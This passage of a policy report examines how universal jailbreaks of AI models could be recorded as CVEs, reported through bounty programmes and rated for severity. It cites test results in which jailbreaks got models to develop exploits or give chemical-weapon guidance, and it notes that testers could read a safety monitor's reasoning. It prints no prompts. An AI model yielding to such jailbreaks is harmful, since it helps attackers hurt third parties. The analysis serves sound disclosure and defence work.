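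Models from a single developer can also differ greatly. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark, scores models out of 100 on their resistance to three known attack methods. One of these, PAIR, adjusts to the model's replies. Against PAIR, Claude-4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20, though all four scored above 94 on both of the other methods. The older Claude-3.5 scored 41 against PAIR, and Grok 3 scored 0. A CNA therefore could not fill in the product field by listing all of a developer's models.

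### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but other testers have jailbroken it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 3 August 2026) also cites a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, co-wrote the leaderboard report, and the article cites the leaderboard alongside the jailbreak.

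The results are compatible because the tests differed so much. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though it acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the strongest models. It sent fixed prompts, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and had no inside information. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which a real attacker would see. OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block AISI's specific jailbreaks by launch, and FAR.AI ran its test in the week of 13 July. So the model could resist cheap combinations of known techniques and still fail against a skilled team with privileged access.

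Other results from AISI fit this explanation. Davies (2025) reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the institute had broken every frontier system it had tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CNAS reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks that used tools within days.

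These times suggest that it is risky to list any model as "unaffected" in a record. Even the best-defended models have resisted only certain attacks, for a limited number of hours, from people with particular advantages. A CVE record normally gives a product's status without any of that detail. The times don't establish a trend, since the testers' methods and access changed along with the models.

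### Why jailbreaks transfer, and where they stop

Timm and colleagues note that disguising a request can put it into a form that the model's safety training covered less well. If similar training at several companies neglected the same unusual forms, one disguise would work on all their models. This is plausible, but FAR.AI's test could not confirm it. The test compared finished products, each with its own training and outer safeguards, so the results could not show which part had failed.

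Davies found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort rather than to smarter models. Timm and colleagues also think the strongest safeguards in their test came from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced such defences with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July.

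That work protects some subjects better than others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert attacks that were universal for biological requests fell from ten to zero. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks. Defences also vary between models in the same family. OpenAI's activation classifiers detect patterns inside a model that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. Because these patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each one. It uses them on GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, but not on Luna, the smallest of the three.

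A weakness common to many models can therefore lead to a serious breach in one product and a refusal in another. For Developer A, the product field of a CVE record would have to specify the model, the classifiers in front of it and the subject of the request.

### Affected versions

In August 2026, OpenAI used the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" for two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that month's updates, introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July model. The card distinguishes the two by month. A CVE record that listed "GPT-5.6 Sol" as affected could mean either model.

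Updates can also change how a model responds to forbidden requests while its name stays the same. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. On a set of difficult sexual requests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 84% to 99%, then fell to 97%. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards outside the model, so the figures reflect changes in the model itself.

Anthropic's product names do not always identify a distinct model or version. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes Claude Mythos as the version of Fable 5 without safeguards, so two names can refer to essentially one model. Fable 5 also kept its name when it returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak that led to its withdrawal. A reader of a CVE record listing only "Fable 5" could not tell whether it referred to the product before or after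 the withdrawal.

The CVE rules partly solve this problem by allowing a record to identify products by date as well as by version. A CNA could write "Model A, as offered before 14 March". This works if the developer made the change everywhere at once and discloses the date. If the change reached the developer's own website in March and its business customers in April, the record would need a separate date for each.

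Most of these problems are common to online software, such as web email. Cattell and colleagues note that CVEs for hosted services are rare, although CNAs have issued some. But it is harder to find out when a flaw first appeared in a hosted model. A company that finds a bug in its email service can usually read the old code to work out when it appeared. To find out when a jailbreak began to work, Developer A would have to rerun it on saved copies of earlier models, together with the classifiers and system prompts in use at the time.

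Developer C's model is easier to identify because it comes as a file that anyone can check. But anyone can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and publish the result under a new name. Fine-tuning may make the model more or less vulnerable to the jailbreak. A scanner can often recognise Log4j inside another product because the code is the same, but it cannot determine from a fine-tuned model's name or file whether the jailbreak still works. The CNA could list the original model and warn that models derived from it might be affected, but it couldn't name them all.

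Open-weight models are also easier to break, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies. As Timm and colleagues point out, someone who has downloaded a model can interfere with how it runs as well as send it prompts. The open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against PAIR in *aiXamine*, higher than any hosted model, but that benchmark only sent prompts. The record for model C would have to distinguish a copy that a company runs behind its own filters from a copy on an attacker's computer.

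### How many attempts prove that it works

A model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next, because the software that runs the model usually chooses its words partly at random. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report about a model therefore has to meet a statistical standard. Their example is a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email has little use, but a simple method that reliably gets messages past the filter is worth reporting.

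The finder in the invented case has ten attempts per model. A standard way to show how much such a small sample proves is the 95% Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96, the limits of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For model A, *p* is 0.7 and *n* is 10, so the limits are (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or roughly 40% and 89%.

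| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| B | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| C | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| D | 0 | 0% to 28% |

These results don't show whether the jailbreak works better on A than on B. If the finder made 100 attempts on A and 70 succeeded, the interval for A's success rate would narrow to between 60% and 78%. The CNA also can't list D as unaffected, because a jailbreak that works a quarter of the time could still be refused ten times in a row. The accurate entry for D is "unknown". Under the CVE rules, the CNA should then resolve that entry within a reasonable time, so somebody has to keep testing a competitor's model.

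FAR.AI's counts of zero have similar limits. By this formula, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 in 1,000. That is still far below the 63 in 1,000 that the team found for Grok 4.5, so the gap between the models is real.

All these calculations depend on an agreed definition of success. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, which agreed with human judgements of 600 responses 89% of the time. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Developer A could run the finder's text, grade the answers more strictly and report a much lower rate, even if neither side had miscalculated. It could also run the model with more reasoning, which generally makes jailbreaks harder.

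To show that a jailbreak is universal, the finder has to try it on many different questions, not on one question ten times. Testers disagree about what else to require. In FAR.AI's test, an attack had to succeed on three quarters of the requests in one area. Davies has in mind a method that supports a harmful process over many exchanges with the model. A jailbreak that gets good answers to separate questions but fails halfway through a long task might be universal by FAR.AI's measure but not by his.

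A CVE record does not have to include how often an attack works. The CNA could put the success rate in the description, along with the number of attempts, the questions and the grading method. But software that reads CVE records would still register a product only as affected, unaffected or unknown.

### What counts as a fixed version

Suppose Developer A changes its classifier and runs the finder's text 100 times without a success. If the jailbreak still worked 3% of the time, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So the retest rules out rates much above 3% with 95% confidence, but not rates of 2% or 1%. (The two-sided Wilson interval has an upper limit of 3.7%.) Developer A would need about 300 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 1%.

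A 3% success rate would be tolerable if an attacker had only one try, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the classifier. OpenAI, for example, may restrict or suspend an account that its monitors flag, but nobody can impose such a limit on a person running model C at home.

The retest also covers only one text. OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks AISI had found, but reported that the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on its own search for universal jailbreaks, and tried its best attack on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on,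 the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The 0% applies only to that attack, and a different one might do better.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about fixes, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Developer A used such a method, its fix might cover hundreds of rewordings that the finder never tried. To check this, testers would need variants that Developer A had not seen when it made the fix, because retrying the original text could not show whether the fix blocked one wording or the whole class.

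Outsiders may be unable to check whether a jailbreak has been fixed. After AISI reported its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the result, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A CVE record that listed the jailbreak as fixed would have relied on OpenAI's unverified claim.

When a fix is incomplete, CVE rules let the CNA either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own identifier or keep using the old one. Apache needed only a few more identifiers to finish fixing Log4j, but some variant of a jailbreak is likely to survive almost every fix. If the CNA keeps the old identifier, the record may never reach a final fixed version, and if it assigns a new one each time, the CVE list will fill with rewordings of the same jailbreak.

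### One identifier or several

CVE counts vulnerabilities mainly by whether they are "independently fixable", meaning that someone can fix one without fixing the other. If a jailbreak works on models from developers A, B and C, a new classifier from A doesn't protect B's or C's models, so the jailbreak looks like three vulnerabilities.

The shared-code rule that gave Log4Shell a single identifier also leads to separate identifiers here. Under that rule, a CNA should assign different identifiers if products don't share the vulnerable code, or if it is unsure whether they do. As far as outsiders can tell, A, B and C have no component in common. A fine-tuned copy of model C is a harder case, since most of its weakness may come from C's weights, and the rules do not make clear whether weights count as code.

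Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product, such as a flawed communication standard. If there is no secure way to use the standard, the CNA must assign one identifier for all the affected products. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable implementation gets its own. Language models follow no common specification, so the rule applies only by analogy, but it comes closest to describing a weakness in shared design. If CNAS is right that every model is vulnerable in principle, the analogy favours one identifier. However, two of FAR.AI's four models withstood attacks that broke the others. This suggests that developers can defend against those attacks, which favours separate identifiers. When the CNA is uncertain, it should again assign different identifiers.

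Within a single developer's model, however, the rules lead to fewer identifiers. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one, so a jailbreak that needs two techniques at once gets one identifier. Two problems also count as one if the CNA cannot tell whether they can be fixed independently, which will often be true of two jailbreak wordings before the developer has tried a fix. On this reading, the 385 expert jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would not need 385 identifiers. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert attacks succeeded in much the same areas on the two vulnerable models (a rank correlation of 0.93), and concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively. A few identifiers might be enough to cover those weak points, but no one can say what they are.

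The invented jailbreak would most likely get three identifiers, one each for A, B and C, however many ways its text could be reworded. Log4Shell's single number let customers of Cisco and Apple see at once that they faced the same problem. A customer of Developer B who looked up B's number would learn about A and C only if someone had added a cross-reference. The rules encourage CNAs to explain how identifiers are related where this is useful, and to work together when they coordinate a disclosure. But A, B and C are competitors, and each would have to agree that its jailbreak was the same as the others'. If later testing showed that model D was also vulnerable, D would need a fourth identifier, and someone would have to update the other three records to mention it.

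## Where a finder can report a jailbreak today

Before anyone can write a record or check a fix, the finder has to report the jailbreak to people who can act on it. Suppose an independent researcher has a text that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to give detailed answers about both biological weapons and hacking, and wants to tell all five developers. The available channels depend on both the developer and the subject of the questions.

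### The biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting universal jailbreaks in biology. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

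According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a winning prompt for the previous model had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. A jailbreak with an independent 75% chance of success on each question would pass all five in a single run only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), though the finder could try again. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The NDA covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

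Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that defeats its classifiers, under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). It gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to its latest model with the current classifiers in place. The model's answers must be detailed and harmful. Anthropic grades them against an internal rubric and decides the payment at its sole discretion.

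Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell others that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

These terms create a problem for a researcher whose jailbreak works on both companies' models. If the researcher submits the text to OpenAI first, it becomes a finding under OpenAI's NDA, and telling Anthropic might breach that agreement. Telling OpenAI after submitting to Anthropic could likewise be a breach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. The researcher could ask for permission to share the jailbreak, but neither company's published terms require it to agree.

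### Reporting a jailbreak on another subject

Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, which it announced after the model returned to public use on 1 July. The US government had lifted export controls on the model the day before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to the programme without an NDA, though Anthropic pays nothing. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

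Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. After the government's intervention, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. Biology may also justify more secrecy because defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but have no similar fix for a newly described pathogen. This difference does not explain why participants must stay silent about a biology jailbreak that no longer works.

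Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks on other subjects by email. Its public security bounty excludes them, but in the policy of 7 May 2026 Anthropic invites people to email them with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely, at least if "safely" means privately. Still, an email address offers researchers less than a bounty programme does. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks sent by email.

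Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. It also asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to third parties until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, but leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Under these terms, a researcher with a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini could apparently tell Google that it works on Gemini, but not yet that it also works on Claude. Google could then fix its own model without learning that the weakness is shared.

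In March, OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The program excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information easily found with a search engine, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. A universal jailbreak for hacking could do much more harm. OpenAI considers rewards case by case for flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and have discrete remedies. The researcher's jailbreak fits those conditions poorly because it would mostly harm people other than the user, and fixing it may require work on several safeguards.

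OpenAI's rewards for software flaws can be higher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the company raised the maximum to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026. Only exceptional findings can earn that much. Other critical flaws in core products earn base bounties of up to $30,000, less than the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

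### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google does accept some prompt attacks. Longpre and colleagues found that its AI bounty accepted three of the four categories of prompt attack it defined and directed content violations to other channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. On another form, the user explains why the content is illegal in their country and sees a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular response, and neither lets the researcher explain the method that produced it, which Google's engineers would need to find the underlying weakness.

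SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have read the report and acted on it without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing more cannot know whether to wait, write again or warn someone else. The article describes no alternative channel at Meta.

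The following table compares the main channels.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who may submit | NDA | Who grades | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI biology bounty** | Universal jailbreaks that pass OpenAI's biology test | Accepted applicants | Yes | OpenAI | Unclear; the NDA covers all findings |
| **Anthropic biology bounty** | Universal jailbreaks that give detailed answers to set biology questions | Accepted applicants | Yes | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |
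| **Anthropic cyber programme** | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Anthropic | Yes |
| **Anthropic email address** | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | Anyone | None required | Anthropic | Yes, about their own services |
| **Google product feedback** | Harmful or illegal responses | Any user | None reported | Google, with no grade sent to the finder | No reported restriction |
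| **SpaceXAI email address** | Problems with its models | Anyone | None reported | SpaceXAI, with no published process | No reported restriction |
| **Meta** | Jailbreaks excluded | No programme | No programme | No programme | No programme |

In every channel that accepts the jailbreak, the company that made the model also judges the report.

### Selling the report to 0DIN

The researcher could instead take the jailbreak to a buyer that makes none of the five models. 0DIN is a bug bounty for generative AI run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Longpre and colleagues say that it accepts reports about any developer's system, shares or coordinates them with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but does not let reporters stay anonymous. Its form has only ten fields, nine of them required.

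0DIN also sells access to the reports it collects. In August 2026, its *Public Disclosures* listed 92 published reports and counted another 767 hidden ones, or 89% of the total. 0DIN offered customers "hundreds of days of early access" to vulnerabilities and told them that AI vendors were using the same reports to make fixes.

This could suit a jailbreak that works on several models, since one submission might reach several developers. Early access could also help companies protect products they have built on those models. But any customer who receives a working method could leak it, so the safety of the arrangement depends on whom 0DIN sells to and how much detail it gives them.

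Criminals might pay for a jailbreak as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is a risk, because a malicious finder may then sell to the black market. Other finders post their jailbreaks on social media, which lets them keep control of their work and get public credit but also makes the method available to everyone else.

### How common these terms are

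Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems while designing FLARE-AI, their tool for sending one report to several organisations. Four of the systems belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other eight belonged to CERT/CC, CISA, the research organisation MITRE, 0DIN, and four bodies or projects that collect reports of AI flaws or incidents: the AI Incident Database, AVID, AIAAIC and the OECD.

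Only 3 of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE's). A researcher who reports to several systems has to rewrite the report for each one.

The team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and asked some red-teamers to file reports on real flaws they had found. Finders wanted short forms, but recipients wanted enough detail to decide how urgent a report was and who should handle it. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

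The count of nine systems that allow public disclosure probably makes publishing a jailbreak look easier than it is. Longpre and colleagues list Anthropic's HackerOne form as allowing anonymity and public disclosure. That description fits Anthropic's security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, but not its biology bounty, which requires an application and an NDA.

A wider study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), covered 264 companies that sell AI products of all kinds, taken from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. It looked for disclosure policies on company websites, on bounty platforms and in standard security contact files, with data up to August 2025. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability, and about 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies,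 although about half of the companies that provide models did.

The researchers also counted how often these policies put each kind of AI problem in or out of scope:

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
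| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of familiar security breaches and of threats to their own property. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies readily accept reports of model extraction because it puts their intellectual property at risk. The jailbreaking figures come from only 11 mentions, and the study predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme. Some companies that exclude jailbreaks still accept reports of them through a separate channel, without paying.

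Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents involving the same companies. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. The incident database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it may underrepresent hidden breaches relative to failures that anyone can see. Even so, the problems the public reports most often are among those the policies are least likely to cover.

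### Why developers exclude jailbreaks or keep them secret

The main argument for secrecy is that criminals can use a leaked jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Anthropic similarly asks researchers, in its security policy, to coordinate the timing of disclosure to avoid harm to its customers and others. The argument may justify keeping jailbreaks secret for longer than software flaws, because variants of a jailbreak often still work after the fix. But it applies mainly to the method, since an attacker would gain very little from a statement that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer blocked it in May.

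Google justifies the exclusion by arguing that problems with model content require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixing these problems needs long-term work. Even if Google is right about the underlying weakness, it could use early reports to block particular jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with AISI's reports.

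According to Piao and colleagues, Google also told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be impossible. The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the attacker usually harms another user by reaching their account or data. It is weaker for a jailbreak that produces malware, because the attacker can use the malware on someone else outside the session.

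Other companies had more practical objections. Eight excluded AI problems that had no demonstrable impact, and seven regarded some of the reported behaviour as expected. Five mentioned reproducibility, including Meta, which excluded problems that people could not reproduce consistently. These are fair reasons to reject a report of a single odd answer, but much weaker reasons to reject a universal jailbreak that the finder has tested many times on dangerous questions.

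### The complaint about NDAs and grading

The fullest criticism of the current channels comes from people who use them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. They know the process first-hand, but they also stand to gain from looser terms. Their evidence is mostly their own experience and the text of the programmes.

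Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to NDAs with no end date. They write that in conventional coordinated disclosure, a researcher agrees to an embargo of a few months and can still warn other affected parties privately. Under the biology bounties, a researcher may never be free to discuss a finding. They argue that this protects companies' reputations more than the public. They would let NDAs still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also allow researchers to report a jailbreak to governments and to other developers whose models it affects.

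The pair also object to developers grading jailbreaks in their own products, often by unpublished rubrics. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. FAR.AI has good contacts at these companies, but in Gleave's experience they listen, then dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The article has no figures on how often developers rate jailbreaks too low. Finders have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade can bring them more money and credit.

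Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. They also want programmes to run all year and cover more subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic now run their biology bounties year-round, though only for people they accept.

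### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking a model for output that the developer's usage policy forbids, so the developer could close the researcher's account or, in a serious dispute, take legal action. Many companies reduce this risk for security research with a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who follow the disclosure rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not.

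Anthropic's security policy contains such a promise. Researchers must act in good faith, obey the law and make no threats to extract payment, and Anthropic alone decides whether they have acted in good faith. But the promise covers research that follows the policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope. Someone who emails a jailbreak at Anthropic's invitation may reasonably expect protection, but the wording does not clearly provide it.

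The policy also forbids researchers from exploiting a vulnerability more than they need to to prove it exists, which is hard to apply to jailbreaks. One harmless demonstration is often enough for a software bug, but to prove that a jailbreak is universal, the researcher has to obtain answers to many forbidden questions, and a developer could dispute how many were necessary. The biology bounties largely avoid this problem because the company supplies the questions and authorises the testing. In exchange, the researcher signs the NDA.

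A safe harbour protects the researcher only from the company that offers it, so the researcher would need permission from all five developers to test the text on their models. A company also cannot waive criminal law. Some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, can be illegal to possess or send, whatever the purpose. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material.

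### Whether liability discourages developers from answering

Developers face a legal risk of their own. If a company receives a report that its model gives instructions for a chemical weapon, and someone later uses those instructions, the victims' lawyers could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this warning and conclude that developers have a perverse incentive not to acknowledge jailbreak reports.

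They cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, but later withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. OpenAI's testimony shows that liability matters to at least one developer, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. SpaceXAI could equally have failed to reply because its inbox was understaffed.

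Ignoring a report is also a poor way to avoid creating evidence, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and an automated reply helps to prove that it arrived. A company that then did nothing might look worse in court than one that investigated and tried to fix the problem. The incentive to avoid evidence is stronger before a report arrives, when a company can avoid learning about jailbreaks by offering no way to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless pay for such reports, although their NDAs also limit who else learns what the companies knew.

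## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to decide whether to adjust a filter next week or take the model offline tonight. For software flaws, people usually start with the CVSS severity score. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was an emergency. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have since published rating scales.

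### What CVSS leaves out

Under CVSS, a typical jailbreak of a hosted chatbot counts as an easy attack, because the attacker works over the network with an ordinary account and needs no action from anyone else. But the chatbot leaks nobody's data and keeps running. If an analyst rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none", the jailbreak scores 0.0 under CVSS version 3.1, the same version under which Log4Shell scored 10.0. If the analyst accepts that the jailbreak slightly harms the safeguard's integrity, the score is 4.3, or "medium".

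Either way, the score is the same whether the chatbot explains how to pick a lock or writes ransomware, because CVSS does not rate what an attacker can do to other people with a model's answer. It also does not rate whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. This hardly matters for Log4Shell, which gave an attacker control of a particular machine, but a jailbroken model provides knowledge and labour that other tools may also provide.

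CVSS has also lost influence in software security. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a CISA directive replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision method called SSVC. It objects that CVSS scores don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the vulnerable system is exposed to them. Another system, EPSS, uses data from security companies to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be difficult because most attempts appear only in developers' logs, and attempts on downloaded models may not be logged at all.

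Resilient Cyber concludes that no single score is enough, but still supports a score for jailbreaks because developers will never eliminate them. It cites a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A developer cannot tell from the proof how hard a model's jailbreak is to find or whether its output is dangerous.

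### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The Amazon researchers whose jailbreak alarmed US officials in June 2026 allegedly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, according to Resilient Cyber.

CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. On 12 June the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

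Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and non-universal, and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". When CNAS published its account on 26 June, the two sides were still negotiating and had not agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's main evidence, according to Resilient Cyber, was its own tests, in which several less capable models reproduced the same demonstrations. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic described the reported bypass as a borderline case of routine defensive work. It also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, verified that result. The government lifted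 the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Haiku 4.5 can find the same vulnerabilities, the demonstrations gave attackers little new. But a researcher trying to show that a safeguard fails may stop at a simple example, and the same technique might have got Fable 5 to do things that Haiku cannot. The term "non-universal" describes how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked for, not how dangerous the answers were, so it doesn't settle how serious the jailbreak was either. The administration's public argument was even weaker. A credible source makes it more likely that the jailbreak existed, but officials also needed to show what an attacker could do with it.

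The accounts by CNAS and Resilient Cyber include neither the prompts nor the exploit code, so readers cannot judge whether the code would have worked against real systems. Officials may have known of results beyond those that Anthropic reproduced. It is unclear whether the new classifier or the comparison with weaker models did more to persuade the government to lift the controls.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

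Anthropic proposed a shared rating system modelled on CVSS when it announced Fable 5's return. It was drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. It then published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, along with a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block.

That list helps to explain why some jailbreaks matter little. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

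- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security professional's normal work. Anthropic blocks them until it can better confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

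The classifiers also block many low-risk requests to create a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak may get past a classifier only for requests in this margin, where the answers are not very harmful.

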